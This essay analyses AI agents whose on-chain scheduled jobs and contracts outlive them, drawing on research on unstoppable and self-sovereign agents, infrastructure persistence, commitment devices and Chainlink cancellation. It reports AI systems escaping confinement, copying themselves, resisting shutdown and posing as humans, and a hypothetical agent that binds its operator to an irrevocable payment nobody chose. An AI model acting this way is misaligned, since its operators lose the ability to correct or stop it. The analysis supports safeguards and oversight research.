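Juels also co-edited *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research consortium of universities. The survey was released in June and revised in August. It defines unstoppable autonomous agents as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". These agents may also have crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Such an agent could arise because somebody deployed it to persist, perhaps maliciously, or because an ordinary service agent escaped its confinement and copied itself.

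The evidence Allen and colleagues cite is about capabilities. The evaluation group METR found that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of further acceleration. Other researchers found that existing models can make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. Allen and colleagues write that copying themselves onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach" for agents, because models succeed at many of the separate steps but not at the whole process, and identity checks are a particular obstacle. The survey's section on unstoppable agents gives no example of one already at large. It ends with the open research question of how to detect and shut down such agents on infrastructure where no single party can intervene.

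An agent needs none of these capabilities to leave a job behind. The company's supplier agent never copied itself or resisted anything, and it could have registered the Monday job in one transaction. So the lack of evidence for unstoppable agents is no reason to doubt that leftover jobs can happen. The evidence that models are getting better at long tasks is also little help in estimating how often agents leave jobs behind.

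The guardrails in the survey fall into two groups. Spending caps and limits on the rate of transactions restrict an agent in advance, while circuit breakers suspend its permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. Caps are much more useful against a leftover job. If the company had limited its agent to 0.1 ETH a week, the agent could have paid at most 0.3 ETH into the payment contract over three weeks, instead of 2.6 ETH at the start. The designer would have received 0.15 ETH of that, leaving enough for three more payments instead of 49. A circuit breaker on the agent's wallet would have done nothing after the shutdown, because the money was leaving the contract rather than the wallet, and at the usual 0.05 ETH a week. Marino and Juels also propose spending limits, along with stop functions in the contracts that agents create and wallets that need a human's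 signature.

Press accounts of the survey differ in emphasis. Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) presents it as a corrective to market enthusiasm because the researchers found that crypto has limited value for AI's main trust and payment problems. In the University of Bern's announcement (2026), Juels warns that combining the two technologies naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". Both accounts can be right, because a combination can be of little use to most people and still be dangerous when a few people use it.

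Crypto Valley Journal also reports that Juels is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, whose business includes the best-known keeper network. This gives him a commercial interest in blockchain automation, which would more likely lead him to play down its risks than to exaggerate them.

### Stages of self-sovereignty

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a preprint from April, give a stricter definition than the IC3 survey. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and can plan and act without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

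- operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight
- resource autonomy: it obtains and manages enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed sponsor
- persistence: it can move or restart elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour or tools as conditions change

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the route to full self-sovereignty. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can stop the agent by ending the process or revoking its credentials. An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period is at least its operating cost (E[R] ≥ C), including model use, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on a particular host, so whoever controls the host can stop it however much money it has. At Level 3, it persists through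 copies, as long as new ones start faster than anyone can take them down. At Level 4, it can also adapt, and its operation no longer depends on its developer's intentions.

These levels measure whether the agent itself survives. The company's supplier agent is at Level 1, where Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial". Ending its process does stop the agent, but the Monday payments continue. Whether a job remains depends on whether the agent scheduled one, not on its level, so even an agent at the bottom of the scale can leave behind a job that runs for a year.

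Running an agent also costs much more than running a scheduled job. Qu and colleagues mention one cheap system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour in certain configurations, or roughly $8,760 a year running continuously. The agent would have to earn that much, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. In a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, which predates the current models, Manus, one of the leading agents at the time, succeeded on only 2.5% of the work. A scheduled job doesn't need to earn anything if someone has paid its small bill in advance.

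Qu and colleagues suggest that a developer might release an agent that nobody controls for profit, ideology, experiment or malice. They also argue that cloud providers and governments could make such agents rare but not impossible. A leftover job doesn't require a developer with any of these motives. It can result from a routine instruction and schedule if the shutdown checklist misses one item.

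### Persistence that comes from the infrastructure

Another line of work explains why software that isn't trying to survive might still be hard to stop. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) treats sovereignty as something software can inherit from the systems it runs on, and uses the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly those systems resist intervention or collapse. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) similarly calls an agent's autonomy "a property of the substrate" instead of a policy that somebody chose. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) contrasts this with a custodian's forbearance. A program on a company's server keeps running because the company lets it, whereas a program on a public blockchain may need nobody's permission.

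This account fits scheduled jobs better than the stages of self-sovereignty do, because it doesn't require the software to be intelligent. The payment contract's persistence comes from Ethereum, and the Monday job's comes from whatever starts the call, so hardness varies with the choice of service. A Gelato task lasted only as long as Gelato kept its machines running, while a self-renewing call on Flow or Hedera can last as long as the blockchain does, if its funds don't run out and no run fails. Hu and Rong also note the main exception, that a contract's creator can end or change it if the code allows it.

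*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design about an imaginary Ethereum standard from 2035 that requires every on-chain agent to have a human owner and an heir. Its scenarios are not evidence that such agents exist, but one of its observations applies to contracts today. An agent freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and it revives when anybody tops up its wallet, even decades later. Similarly, the payment contract would be empty after the 52nd payment, but the Monday payments would start again if somebody sent it more ETH while the keeper network still had the job and money for fees.

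In a later paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish two reasons why holding people responsible may fail. An accountability gap exists when nobody can identify a responsible party, and an incapacitation gap exists when the responsible party is known but cannot change the running system. The company with the wiped key faces an incapacitation gap, because it could not stop the payments even if a court ordered it to. As a real-world precedent, Hu and Rong cite Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that makes payments harder to trace. A Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, and the contracts kept working. The case shows that punishing a person need not stop a contract, but it involved no AI agent, and the calls to the contracts came from people who wanted the service.

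### No documented case so far

This research has turned up no documented case of a leftover job from an AI agent. The mishaps that Marino and Juels list, including the $450,000 tip, happened while the agents were running. So did the most serious recent incident. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation the month before. According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary on the incident, the agents did not copy themselves or look for replacement computing power, as they might have if they were trying to survive a shutdown.

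The closest live example is Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024 on which AI agents hold wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing and create successor agents. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the person who deploys an agent there cannot terminate it alone. But these agents keep running themselves, so they are not examples of a job outliving its agent. Qu and colleagues consider them fragile because most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty tokens.

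An AI agent can be stopped even when nobody can change its on-chain rules. One example is the Solana agent described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), whose developers permanently gave up the power to change them on 2 August 2026. The agent still needs Solana to keep producing blocks, money in its wallet, a program on the operator's machine to produce proofs of its computations, and a signed report on its surroundings for each cycle. The operator controls both the program and the signing key for the reports, and can stop the agent by withholding either.

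The lack of a documented leftover job is weak evidence that none exists. Few agents may be capable of leaving one, since most of more than 1,900 AI-agent crypto projects show no clear sign of trading autonomously, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. A leftover job would also be easy to miss, because Chainlink's registry has no field for whether a job's admin was a person or an AI agent, or whether that agent is still running.

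## The view that on-chain automation can usually be stopped

A scheduled job left behind by an agent runs without it, but still depends on other people. Some writers think this kind of dependence means claims of unstoppable automation are exaggerated. Most of them discussed AI agents with wallets, not scheduled jobs, and their argument is much stronger for agents.

### The chain behind a scheduled job

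The Monday payment reaches the designer only if several parties cooperate. A keeper has to send the transaction, and keeper networks can close. Somebody has to have funded the gas, fees and payments. Validators have to include the transaction in a block. If the contract paid in a stablecoin instead of ETH, the issuer would have to not freeze the money. A job that uses an AI model also needs a company to supply the model, and usually another to rent out the server. According to this argument, somebody can nearly always stop the job because any one of these parties can interrupt it.

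The view that on-chain automation can usually be stopped is true only of links that depend on a single party. Gelato's tasks ran on Gelato's machines, so Gelato could stop all of them. An open job pays whoever starts it, so it still runs if one keeper refuses and another is willing. A job therefore continues as long as each link has at least one willing party.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a job depends on five links, each filled by a single party with an independent 10% chance of dropping out in a given year. The job survives the year with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any one of ten parties could fill one of the links, that link would almost never fail, and the job's chance of surviving would rise to 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

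Either way, the job has a fair chance of breaking down by accident, but a company that wants to stop a payment before next Monday needs a party that will act when asked. Automation can be "stopped" in either sense, and evidence that it is fragile does not show that anyone in particular controls it.

### What a wallet adds to an agent

Allen and colleagues end their survey with a chapter on five misconceptions about crypto and AI, including the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is a running program's resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since an administrator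 can switch off the servers they run on.

According to Allen and colleagues, a wallet provides neither kind, only automation, meaning that the agent can trade and pay without a person approving each step. Agents can get that from ordinary financial systems too. They acknowledge that blockchain payments are more neutral, because the network treats an agent's transaction like anybody else's.

The same survey lists unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining crypto and AI. The two positions are compatible, because an agent that nobody could shut down would need much more than a wallet, including computers that nobody could switch off.

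The distinction works less well for the company's supplier agent. Allen and colleagues introduce execution autonomy through smart contracts, which people often call autonomous because they resist shutdown. The agent could make decisions and was easy to switch off. By creating the payment contract and registering the job, it moved one of its decisions out of a system the company controls and into a contract that makes no decisions but is hard to switch off. Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* summarizes the survey's point as that a wallet makes a model neither smarter nor harder to shut down. That is correct, but the wallet did let the agent create a contract that is harder to shut down than the agent.

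### How many agents act without a person

If few AI agents can use a blockchain without human help, few can leave scheduled jobs running there after they are shut down. The most often cited evidence for the premise is *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto projects that present themselves as AI investors. Two of the three researchers list an affiliation with Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third is at IC3 and the blockchain company Ava Labs.

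They began with 1,900 projects that CoinGecko, a tracker of token markets, had tagged as AI and that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025. They added 182 venture-funded companies from another database, 52 of which were already on the list, then kept only the projects that used decentralised finance, existed mainly for investment and claimed to use AI. That left 1,035, and they picked ten of these by hand, favouring the largest and aiming for a range of strategies.

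Three of the ten (Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) actively traded pooled money. Axal and Giza put users' money into passive strategies such as lending or staking. The other five gave investment advice or simulated trades. One of these, TrueNorth, could help carry out a trade but needed the user's approval.

Four of the projects had public wallet addresses, so anyone could look up their transactions. But Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. Clear evidence for autonomous trading is therefore lacking partly because blockchain records do not show who or what made a decision.

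Yu and colleagues also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, two platforms for building agents. Users had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, but its team described most as "basic API integrations", or simple connections to other services. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. ElizaOS agents get the ability to trade from optional plug-ins, and an agent without a plug-in that can send transactions could not register a keeper job either.

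The rest of the study by Yu and colleagues covers the gains and losses of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain and of the 925,323 wallets that held their tokens. By the end of February 2026, the projects' own funds had gained $34.3 million, mostly on paper, while the token holders had lost a total of $191.7 million. These figures are a reason not to buy the tokens, but they are irrelevant to whether anyone could stop an agent.

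The Defiant reported that most AI-agent platforms show no evidence of autonomous trading and gave the figure of more than 1,900 projects alongside. That overstates the finding, because Yu and colleagues based their conclusion about autonomy on ten projects and two sets of interviews, not all 1,900 projects. They say the ten are not a representative sample. They also left out trading bots that people run on their own computers and covered only one boom and bust. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), which calls the study the most systematic audit of the category so far, more cautiously reports a lack of clear evidence in many of the sampled deployments.

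Other researchers call agents autonomous more readily. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey that examines 20 projects closely, classifies Billy Bets as fully autonomous because it places sports bets around the clock without human intervention. Under Yu and colleagues' standard, that label would require proof of what started each bet.

The larger problem with applying the study to leftover jobs is that it is about trading. The supplier agent never traded. It only needed to create a contract and register a call, which an agent that is bad at picking tokens can do. Giza, which the study does not count as an active trader, reported 30,000 agents managing about $6.9 million. A service that keeps moving its customers' savings to wherever they earn the most seems a likelier source of scheduled calls than an agent that bets on new tokens. The study does not report how often any of these projects use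 keepers.

### The agent that was to fund itself

CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that on 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced on X that he had built the first AI able to pay for its own existence, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. The software is open source, and the project's page, Conway Research's *Automaton*, defines an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, Wen thinks AI is now held back by permission rather than intelligence, because the internet assumes that its users are human. He responded with Conway Terminal, a system that lets agents act online and pay with x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase.

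Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied on 19 February. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes the opening of his post, "Bro, this is wrong." He objected that Wen was lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, which today produces slop instead of solving useful problems and, with more powerful AI, would raise the risk of an irreversible disaster. He also objected to the word "sovereign", because the Automaton ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank quotes him accusing Wen of encouraging the idea that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored".

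Only the objection about OpenAI and Anthropic supports the view that such agents can be stopped. If either company closed the account that an agent used, the agent would have to find another model or stop working. Buterin's warning about an irreversible outcome concerns future systems, and he clearly did not expect dependence on these companies to be enough protection against them. ForkLog reports that he was also promoting a change to Ethereum that would make it harder for validators to exclude transactions, including an agent's.

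The agents also depended on Wen. In an update on the project's page, he wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, his hosting service, to make "more homes for automatons". TBPN Digest (2026) reports that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Wen was therefore paying for the machines up front, though the agents may have been paying him back. He was deliberately vague about which of their strategies made money, so outsiders had little basis for checking the claim that the agents funded themselves.

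Wen had a partial answer to the point about hosted models. In his essay, as ChainCatcher reports it, he argued that open models trail the best ones by only months, that they keep getting cheaper to run, and that people already run agents on Mac Minis and personal servers. An agent that uses an open model on its owner's computer has no model provider to cut it off. The owner can still unplug the computer, but a regulator or a victim would first have to find the owner, which is harder than finding a company like OpenAI.

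### What Marino and Juels concede

Marino and Juels, who argue that blockchains make harmful agents harder to stop, call many of the opposing views reasonable. Their main concession is that there are several ways to block or undo an agent's actions, including intervention by exchanges and stablecoin issuers, emergency exits in contracts, and a rollback of Ethereum itself. They add that the public record can help investigators trace an address to a person.

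Most of these measures would do little to stop the Monday payment. An exchange could make it harder for the designer to spend his ETH, but the contract would keep sending it. ETH has no issuer that could freeze it. The public record would help the company find the contract, but not change its code. Ethereum's history would not be rewritten over 2.45 ETH. An emergency exit would work, but the only function in the agent's contract is *pay*.

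Marino and Juels also doubt how well some of the controls work against people who want to avoid them. They can use exchanges that barely check identities, or services that mix many users' money to hide its source. Stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. An honest company with a forgotten job would welcome a freeze but has nobody to ask for one.

Another concession is that fears about AI error, misuse and misalignment may be "overblown", and that better training may make agents safe. This would weaken the case about the pyramid scheme, which starts with an agent that misreads its instructions or ignores their spirit. It would weaken the case about the Monday payment much less, because that agent did what the company wanted. Better training could help a little there, since a more careful agent might have given the contract an end date or told somebody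 about the job, but even a perfectly obedient agent can leave a job behind.

### Cutting off the model leaves the job

Suppose the company leaves the agent running, but its model provider closes the account on the Wednesday after the third payment. The next request returns an error, and the agent can't choose any new actions. The Monday payments continue, as they do when the company switches the agent off. Each payment is a fixed call that needs no model, because the agent made all the decisions when it wrote the contract and registered the job.

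EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* makes the point that an agent's blockchain side may be decentralised while the model behind it is not. The Monday job uses only the blockchain side. Other arrangements use both, and cutting off the model or the server affects them differently:

| Arrangement | If the model provider cuts the agent off | If the company's server goes down |
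|---|---|---|
| The agent signs each payment itself | Payments stop | Payments stop |
| A keeper calls *pay* every Monday | Payments continue | Payments continue |
| The job asks the agent's server for an amount each week | Payments stop, unless the server can answer without the model | Payments stop |
| The job launches a new copy of the agent on a rented server | The copy starts but can't decide anything, unless it uses another provider | The copy starts, because it runs elsewhere |

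The argument from dependence is strongest in the last row, where the chain of dependencies is longest and somebody could withhold any of several links. The fixed call has the shortest chain.

That short chain leaves out the parties that the company deals with directly. The company can close its model account and shut down its server, but the Monday job uses neither. Someone paid for the job in advance, so refusing to pay more has no effect until that money runs out. The remaining keepers and validators could refuse to handle the call, but they earn fees for handling it.

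## The view that some contracts should be impossible to cancel

The company has nobody who can stop the Monday payment, and the designer may think that is a good thing. The agent's contract promised him 52 payments. For people in his position, the contract's main advantage is that it has no stop function. If the company could cancel the payments whenever it liked, he would have had little reason to plan around the money.

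### Promises and commitment

*Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the general argument to the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that a party can gain by limiting its own options. The commitment helps only if others believe the party will honour it. Legal contracts and reputation are the usual ways of persuading them, but contracts leave gaps and cost money to enforce, and reputation works only if people can see how the party behaves and the party cares about the future.

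A smart contract can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, so nobody needs to trust the payer. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that this lets people reach results that ordinary self-interest would rule out. For example, suppose two firms can each put 10 ETH into a project that returns 1.6 ETH for every 1 ETH invested, split equally between them regardless of who paid. If both invest, each gains 6 ETH. If only one does, each receives 8 ETH, so the investor loses 2 ETH and the other firm gains 8 ETH. Each firm does better by not investing, whatever the other does, so neither invests.

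A contract can solve this by taking a 10 ETH deposit from each firm and investing only when it has both, with a refund otherwise, which makes depositing safe. But the solution fails if one firm can withdraw its deposit after the other's money has gone into the project. A right to cancel before the second deposit arrives would do no harm.

An irrevocable promise to pay also requires the promisor to give up control of the money. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* proves that no restriction on an asset is irrevocable if the holder of the key can always authorise a transaction that weakens it. On an ordinary Ethereum account, the holder can send the asset to a new address. If the company had kept the designer's 2.6 ETH in its own wallet and promised to pay him weekly, he would have depended on its goodwill. The agent's contract guaranteed his payments because it took the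 money at the start.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents also benefit from binding agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a game that combined bargaining with moving towards a goal. Contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could produce better cooperation than regular trading. This supports enforceable agreements, but an enforceable agreement can still let one side cancel on agreed terms.

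### Vesting streams and timelocks

A vesting stream pays out an award gradually, as the recipient earns it. Suppose a company promises an engineer 48 ETH over four years and puts the whole amount into a contract with one function:

```
function release():
    earned = 48 ETH × (now - start) / 4 years, up to 48 ETH
    amount = earned - alreadyPaid
    alreadyPaid = earned
    send amount to the engineer
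```

Anybody can call *release*, and a call made three months late pays all three months. After 18 months, the engineer has earned 18 ETH and the contract holds the other 30. She can read the code before accepting the job and see that it has no function for returning the money, so she knows the company can't take the 30 ETH back.

If the company had a stop function that sent the unearned ETH to any address the caller chose, a thief with the company's key could take all 30. A new owner could cancel the stream to save money, or threaten to do so unless the engineer accepted worse terms. A government could order the company to cancel. Hard-coding the refund address would remove the thief's profit but leave the other two problems.

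A governance timelock protects a group of people instead of one. Some services on blockchains let the holders of a token vote on changes, and a timelock makes each approved change wait before it takes effect:

```
function queue(action):
    require the vote approved this action
    readyTime[action] = now + 7 days

function execute(action):
    require action is in the queue
    require now >= readyTime[action]
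    remove action from the queue
    carry out action
```

Users who dislike the change have seven days to withdraw their money. After that, any address can call *execute*, so the service's staff can't block a decision by declining to carry it out. The caller earns no fee, but somebody who benefits from the change will usually make the call.

An action queued in a timelock can also outlast the agent that queued it. If an agent queues an approved action on Monday and its operator switches it off on Wednesday, anybody can still carry out the action the following Monday. The designers could let a named party cancel actions during the delay, which would help if the agent had queued something by mistake. But that party, or a thief with its key, could then veto any decision.

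### The Parity wallets

The best-known case of a stop function being used by the wrong person dates from 6 November 2017. Parity Technologies, a software company, made Ethereum wallets that needed several owners to approve a payment. Each wallet held its own ether and list of owners but relied on one shared contract, called a library, for most of its code. Parity had adapted the library from a complete wallet, so the library still had functions for naming an owner and for deleting an old wallet.

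The library itself had no owner. A user named devops199 called the first function, became the owner, and then called the second. The user's GitHub report, *anyone can kill your contract*, includes the sentence "I accidentally killed it." The wallets still held their ether, but they now passed every instruction to an address with no code, so withdrawal requests did nothing.

Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017) quotes Parity's count of the damage as 587 wallets and 513,774.16 ether, worth about $170 million at that week's price of $330.50. A contributor had recommended a fix in August, but Parity had considered it a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update.

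The case shows that a stop function can be dangerous even if its developers never expect anyone to use it. The user did not need to steal a key. According to the cryptocurrency website Coin Bureau, Parity acknowledged that a new owner could not have done anything if the deletion function had been removed from the code.

However, fixed code also made the loss permanent, because the wallets had the library's address written into them and their owners could not switch to a working copy. If the function had only paused the library, somebody could have restarted it later. Parity's experience is therefore a better argument against irreversible deletion than against stop functions in general.

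The owners then asked the whole network to help. Ethereum had intervened once before, in 2016, after an attack on an investment fund called The DAO. That intervention involved about 3.6 million ETH, and *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) describes it as an "irregular state change" that moved ether out of a list of accounts without any transaction from their owners. But a proposal to restore Parity's library failed in a vote in 2018. *EIP-XXXX*, a newer draft written on behalf of the affected owners, says the ether is still frozen and proposes a general rule for restoring such libraries. One reply to the draft predicts that developers will pay it little attention because it would set a precedent.

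The network as a whole can still override a contract that nobody can cancel, but the contract's users can't count on it to do so, even when a very large sum is at stake.

### Ethereum's restriction on deletion

SELFDESTRUCT, the instruction that deleted Parity's library, used to remove a contract's code and stored data and send its ether to a chosen address. *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you* (2024) reports that Ethereum restricted it in the Dencun upgrade of March 2024. Under the new rule, set out in Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-6780*, SELFDESTRUCT still sends out the ether but leaves the code and data in place, unless the contract destroys itself in the same transaction that created it.

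Ethereum's developers restricted SELFDESTRUCT to prepare for a new way of storing data, not to strengthen commitments. The new method would scatter an account's entries, making it impractical to find and delete them all. The restriction still means that nobody can delete an established contract any more. *EIP-XXXX* concludes that the Parity accident cannot recur, although it wrongly says that SELFDESTRUCT no longer exists. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes a further change to the instruction, which can still clear a contract created in the same transaction.

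Suppose the agent had given its payment contract a function that let the company call SELFDESTRUCT. Before 2024, the Monday call would have reached an address with no code. Now the company would get its 2.45 ETH back, but *pay* would remain, and the keeper's next call would fail only because the contract had no ETH left.

Developers can also still write contracts whose behaviour somebody can change. *EIP-6780* itself recommends proxies for this purpose. A proxy passes each call to a second contract, and an administrator can point the proxy to a different one. Somebody who has checked the code behind a proxy therefore can't be sure that it will behave the same way later.

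Hacking Distributed's *ether resurrection* (2017) found a similar problem in Parity's early rescue proposals, which would have let the creator of a deleted contract put different code at the same address. For the designer, that would be worse than a stop function, because a company that can rewrite the contract could redirect his future payments as well as stop them.

### Criminal contracts

*The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) shows that the guarantees that protect the designer can also protect criminals. A criminal who hires a stranger normally has to trust the stranger, use a go-between, or rely on a reputation system, which the police may have infiltrated. A contract can replace all three by holding the reward and releasing it only when the criminal's conditions are met. Juels and colleagues call such a contract "commission-fair" if it guarantees that the crime and the payment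 both happen or that neither does. In some cases, they write, a criminal can "set up a contract and walk away".

Irrevocable offers can also hurt the criminals who make them. In one of the paper's examples, the intended victim could make the theft worthless and then collect the reward, so the criminal would need a way to cancel. Allen and colleagues revisit the danger under the name "AI-powered rogue smart contracts". An AI model might be able to judge whether something has happened in the outside world, which ordinary code struggles to do.

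Criminals won't add a stop function for the police to use. A convention that contracts should have one would therefore mostly affect honest people, and controlling criminal contracts would require a rule that the blockchain itself enforces.

### Commitments that the operator never chose

Schelling's argument concerns a party that chooses to limit its own options, but in the running example the agent limited the company's options. The company may have asked it to keep paying the designer, meaning for as long as he was useful, and the agent turned that into 52 payments that can't be cancelled. Enforcing the contract protects the designer, but it holds the company to a decision that nobody there made. Buterin's worry about the growing distance between AI systems and human feedback applies here, since feedback that arrives late can't change an irrevocable contract.

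One reply is to make only agent-created contracts cancellable. Marino and Juels propose research on such stop functions. They think blockchain users' acceptance of these controls will depend critically on limiting them to AI agents. The agent's payment contract could then be cancelled, while the engineer's vesting stream would stay irrevocable.

It is hard to tell people's contracts from agents' contracts because a blockchain does not record whether a person or an agent made them. Marino and Juels suggest watching for transaction patterns that point to an agent, but a pattern is weak grounds for cancelling somebody's contract. Some cases are also mixed, since an agent may write a contract that a person signs without reading, or a person may decide every term and leave the agent to submit it.

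Both companies and agents would have reasons to lie about who made a contract. A company that regretted a deal could claim that its agent had made it, while an agent could pose as a person so that its promises would be irrevocable and count for more. Hu and Fangting imagine the second case in their fictional 2035 standard, where an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf. The rule could cause trouble even without fraud, because an honest counterparty would still need to know which kind of contract was on offer.

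A label that both sides see before they agree would avoid much of this. If the company registers the address as belonging to an AI agent, and the contract includes a stop function from the start, the designer can read the terms and decide whether to accept them. But a voluntary label works only for operators who want their agents to be identifiable.

### What a counterparty loses

If the designer's contract had let the company cancel after switching off the agent on the Wednesday after the third payment, his loss would have depended on what he had already done in return for the money.

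If the company pays him each Monday for the previous week's work, an immediate cancellation costs him at most one payment of 0.05 ETH. If he delivered the whole year's work at the start, he loses 2.45 ETH. If he turned down another client to keep the year free, he loses the difference between 2.45 ETH and whatever he can earn instead. He might be able to sue the company, but only if he knows who it is.

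He would also have asked for a higher price before agreeing. If he had to deliver everything first and saw a 10% chance that the company would cancel before paying anything, a promise of 2.6 ETH would be worth 2.34 ETH to him on average, so he would need to ask for about 2.89 ETH to make up the difference. A company that never intended to cancel would still pay extra for the right to do so.

A notice period would split the loss between the company and the designer. With four weeks' notice, the designer would receive four more payments, 0.2 ETH in total, and the company would recover 2.25 ETH. That is reasonable if he works week by week, but not if he has already delivered everything. In that case, the contract should let the company recover only money he has not yet earned, as in a vesting stream the company can end.

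*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a more exact arrangement, in which a third party that both sides trust runs software that holds the payment until an agent proves it has finished the agreed work. The software then releases the money without asking the client, so the client cannot withhold it. This suits work that a computer can check, such as delivering a file in a given format, but it is harder to prove that a logo is good.

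Many scheduled jobs have no counterparty. If the agent had scheduled a weekly transfer between two of the company's accounts, or a daily trade with the company's money, nobody outside the company would have relied on it. The commitment argument is no reason to make such a job irrevocable, whether a person or an agent set it up.

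## Who can cancel a scheduled job

Even when nobody would object to ending a job, the company's ability to cancel it depends on the service that runs it and on the address the agent named as job admin. Cancelling a job only stops the keepers from calling the contract. If the company cancelled the Monday job, the 2.45 ETH would stay in the agent's payment contract, which the keeper network never controlled.

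### Cancelling a Chainlink job

Chainlink's *Cancel an Upkeep and Withdraw Funds* explains how a job's admin cancels it and recovers the remaining LINK. The admin needs the job's ID, a long number that appears in Chainlink's web app when the admin connects a wallet. Anyone who knows the admin address can also find the ID with a lookup tool. The admin calls *cancelUpkeep* on the registry, waits for a number of blocks, and calls *withdrawFunds*, which sends the LINK to any address the admin chooses. If the admin tries to withdraw too early, the transaction fails.

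The wait gives keepers time to finish any run they have already sent. In versions 1.2 and 2.1 of the registry it lasts 50 blocks, which is about ten minutes on Ethereum and under two minutes on Optimism, a cheaper network with faster blocks. The job stays valid until the wait is over, so if the company cancelled at 08:55 on a Monday, the 09:00 payment might still go out. Cancelling on the Wednesday would leave plenty of time.

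Cancelling a little-used job also costs money. Chainlink's *Supported Blockchain Networks* lists a minimum that each job must spend over its lifetime, 0.1 LINK on Ethereum and Polygon and 0.02 LINK on Base. If somebody cancels a job before it has spent that much, the registry keeps the difference. At the Polygon price of about 0.0067 LINK per run, the Monday job would have spent 0.02 LINK by the time the company switched off the agent. The registry would keep another 0.08 LINK, and the company would get back 4.9 of the 5 LINK the agent deposited.

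### The powers of the registry's owner

According to Chainlink's guide, only the job admin can cancel a job and withdraw its balance. The registry's code is different. This is the cancellation function in version 2.3, simplified from Chainlink's *AutomationRegistryLogicA2_3*:

```
function cancelUpkeep(id):
    require the job exists and nobody has cancelled it
    require the caller is the registry's owner or the job's admin
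    lastValidBlock = current block
    if the caller is not the owner:
        lastValidBlock = current block + delay
    remove the job from the list of active jobs
    keep back any shortfall on the minimum spend
```

The registry's owner, an address with special powers over the whole contract, can cancel any customer's job with immediate effect. Version 1.2, whose code is on Etherscan, a website for looking up blockchain records, has the same rule. In that version, the owner can also cut short the 50-block wait after an admin has cancelled. Version 2.1 probably has the same rule, because it has an error message called *OnlyCallableByOwnerOrAdmin*.

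The guide is right about the money, at least for version 1.2, where only the admin can withdraw a job's balance. The owner can collect cancellation fees and any LINK sent to the registry by mistake, but can't withdraw a customer's deposit. In version 2.3, only the admin can move a job to a newer registry.

The owner can also stop every job at once. In version 1.2, only the owner can pause the registry, and keepers can't run any jobs until the owner lifts the pause. Admins can still cancel their jobs during a pause. Versions 2.1 and 2.3 have a similar pause, and in version 2.1 nobody can add new jobs during it either.

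Chainlink has used this power on older registries. In *Migrating upkeeps on paused registries* (2024), a notice dated 30 July, it told customers with jobs still on those registries that they could only migrate or cancel the jobs. If the Monday job had been on one of those registries, the pause would have stopped the keepers' calls whether or not anyone at Chainlink knew about the job.

A pause is less final than a cancellation. If the owner paused the registry for four weeks and then lifted the pause, the Monday payments would resume with the same 2.45 ETH in the contract. The designer would still receive 49 payments, and the last would arrive four weeks later than planned.

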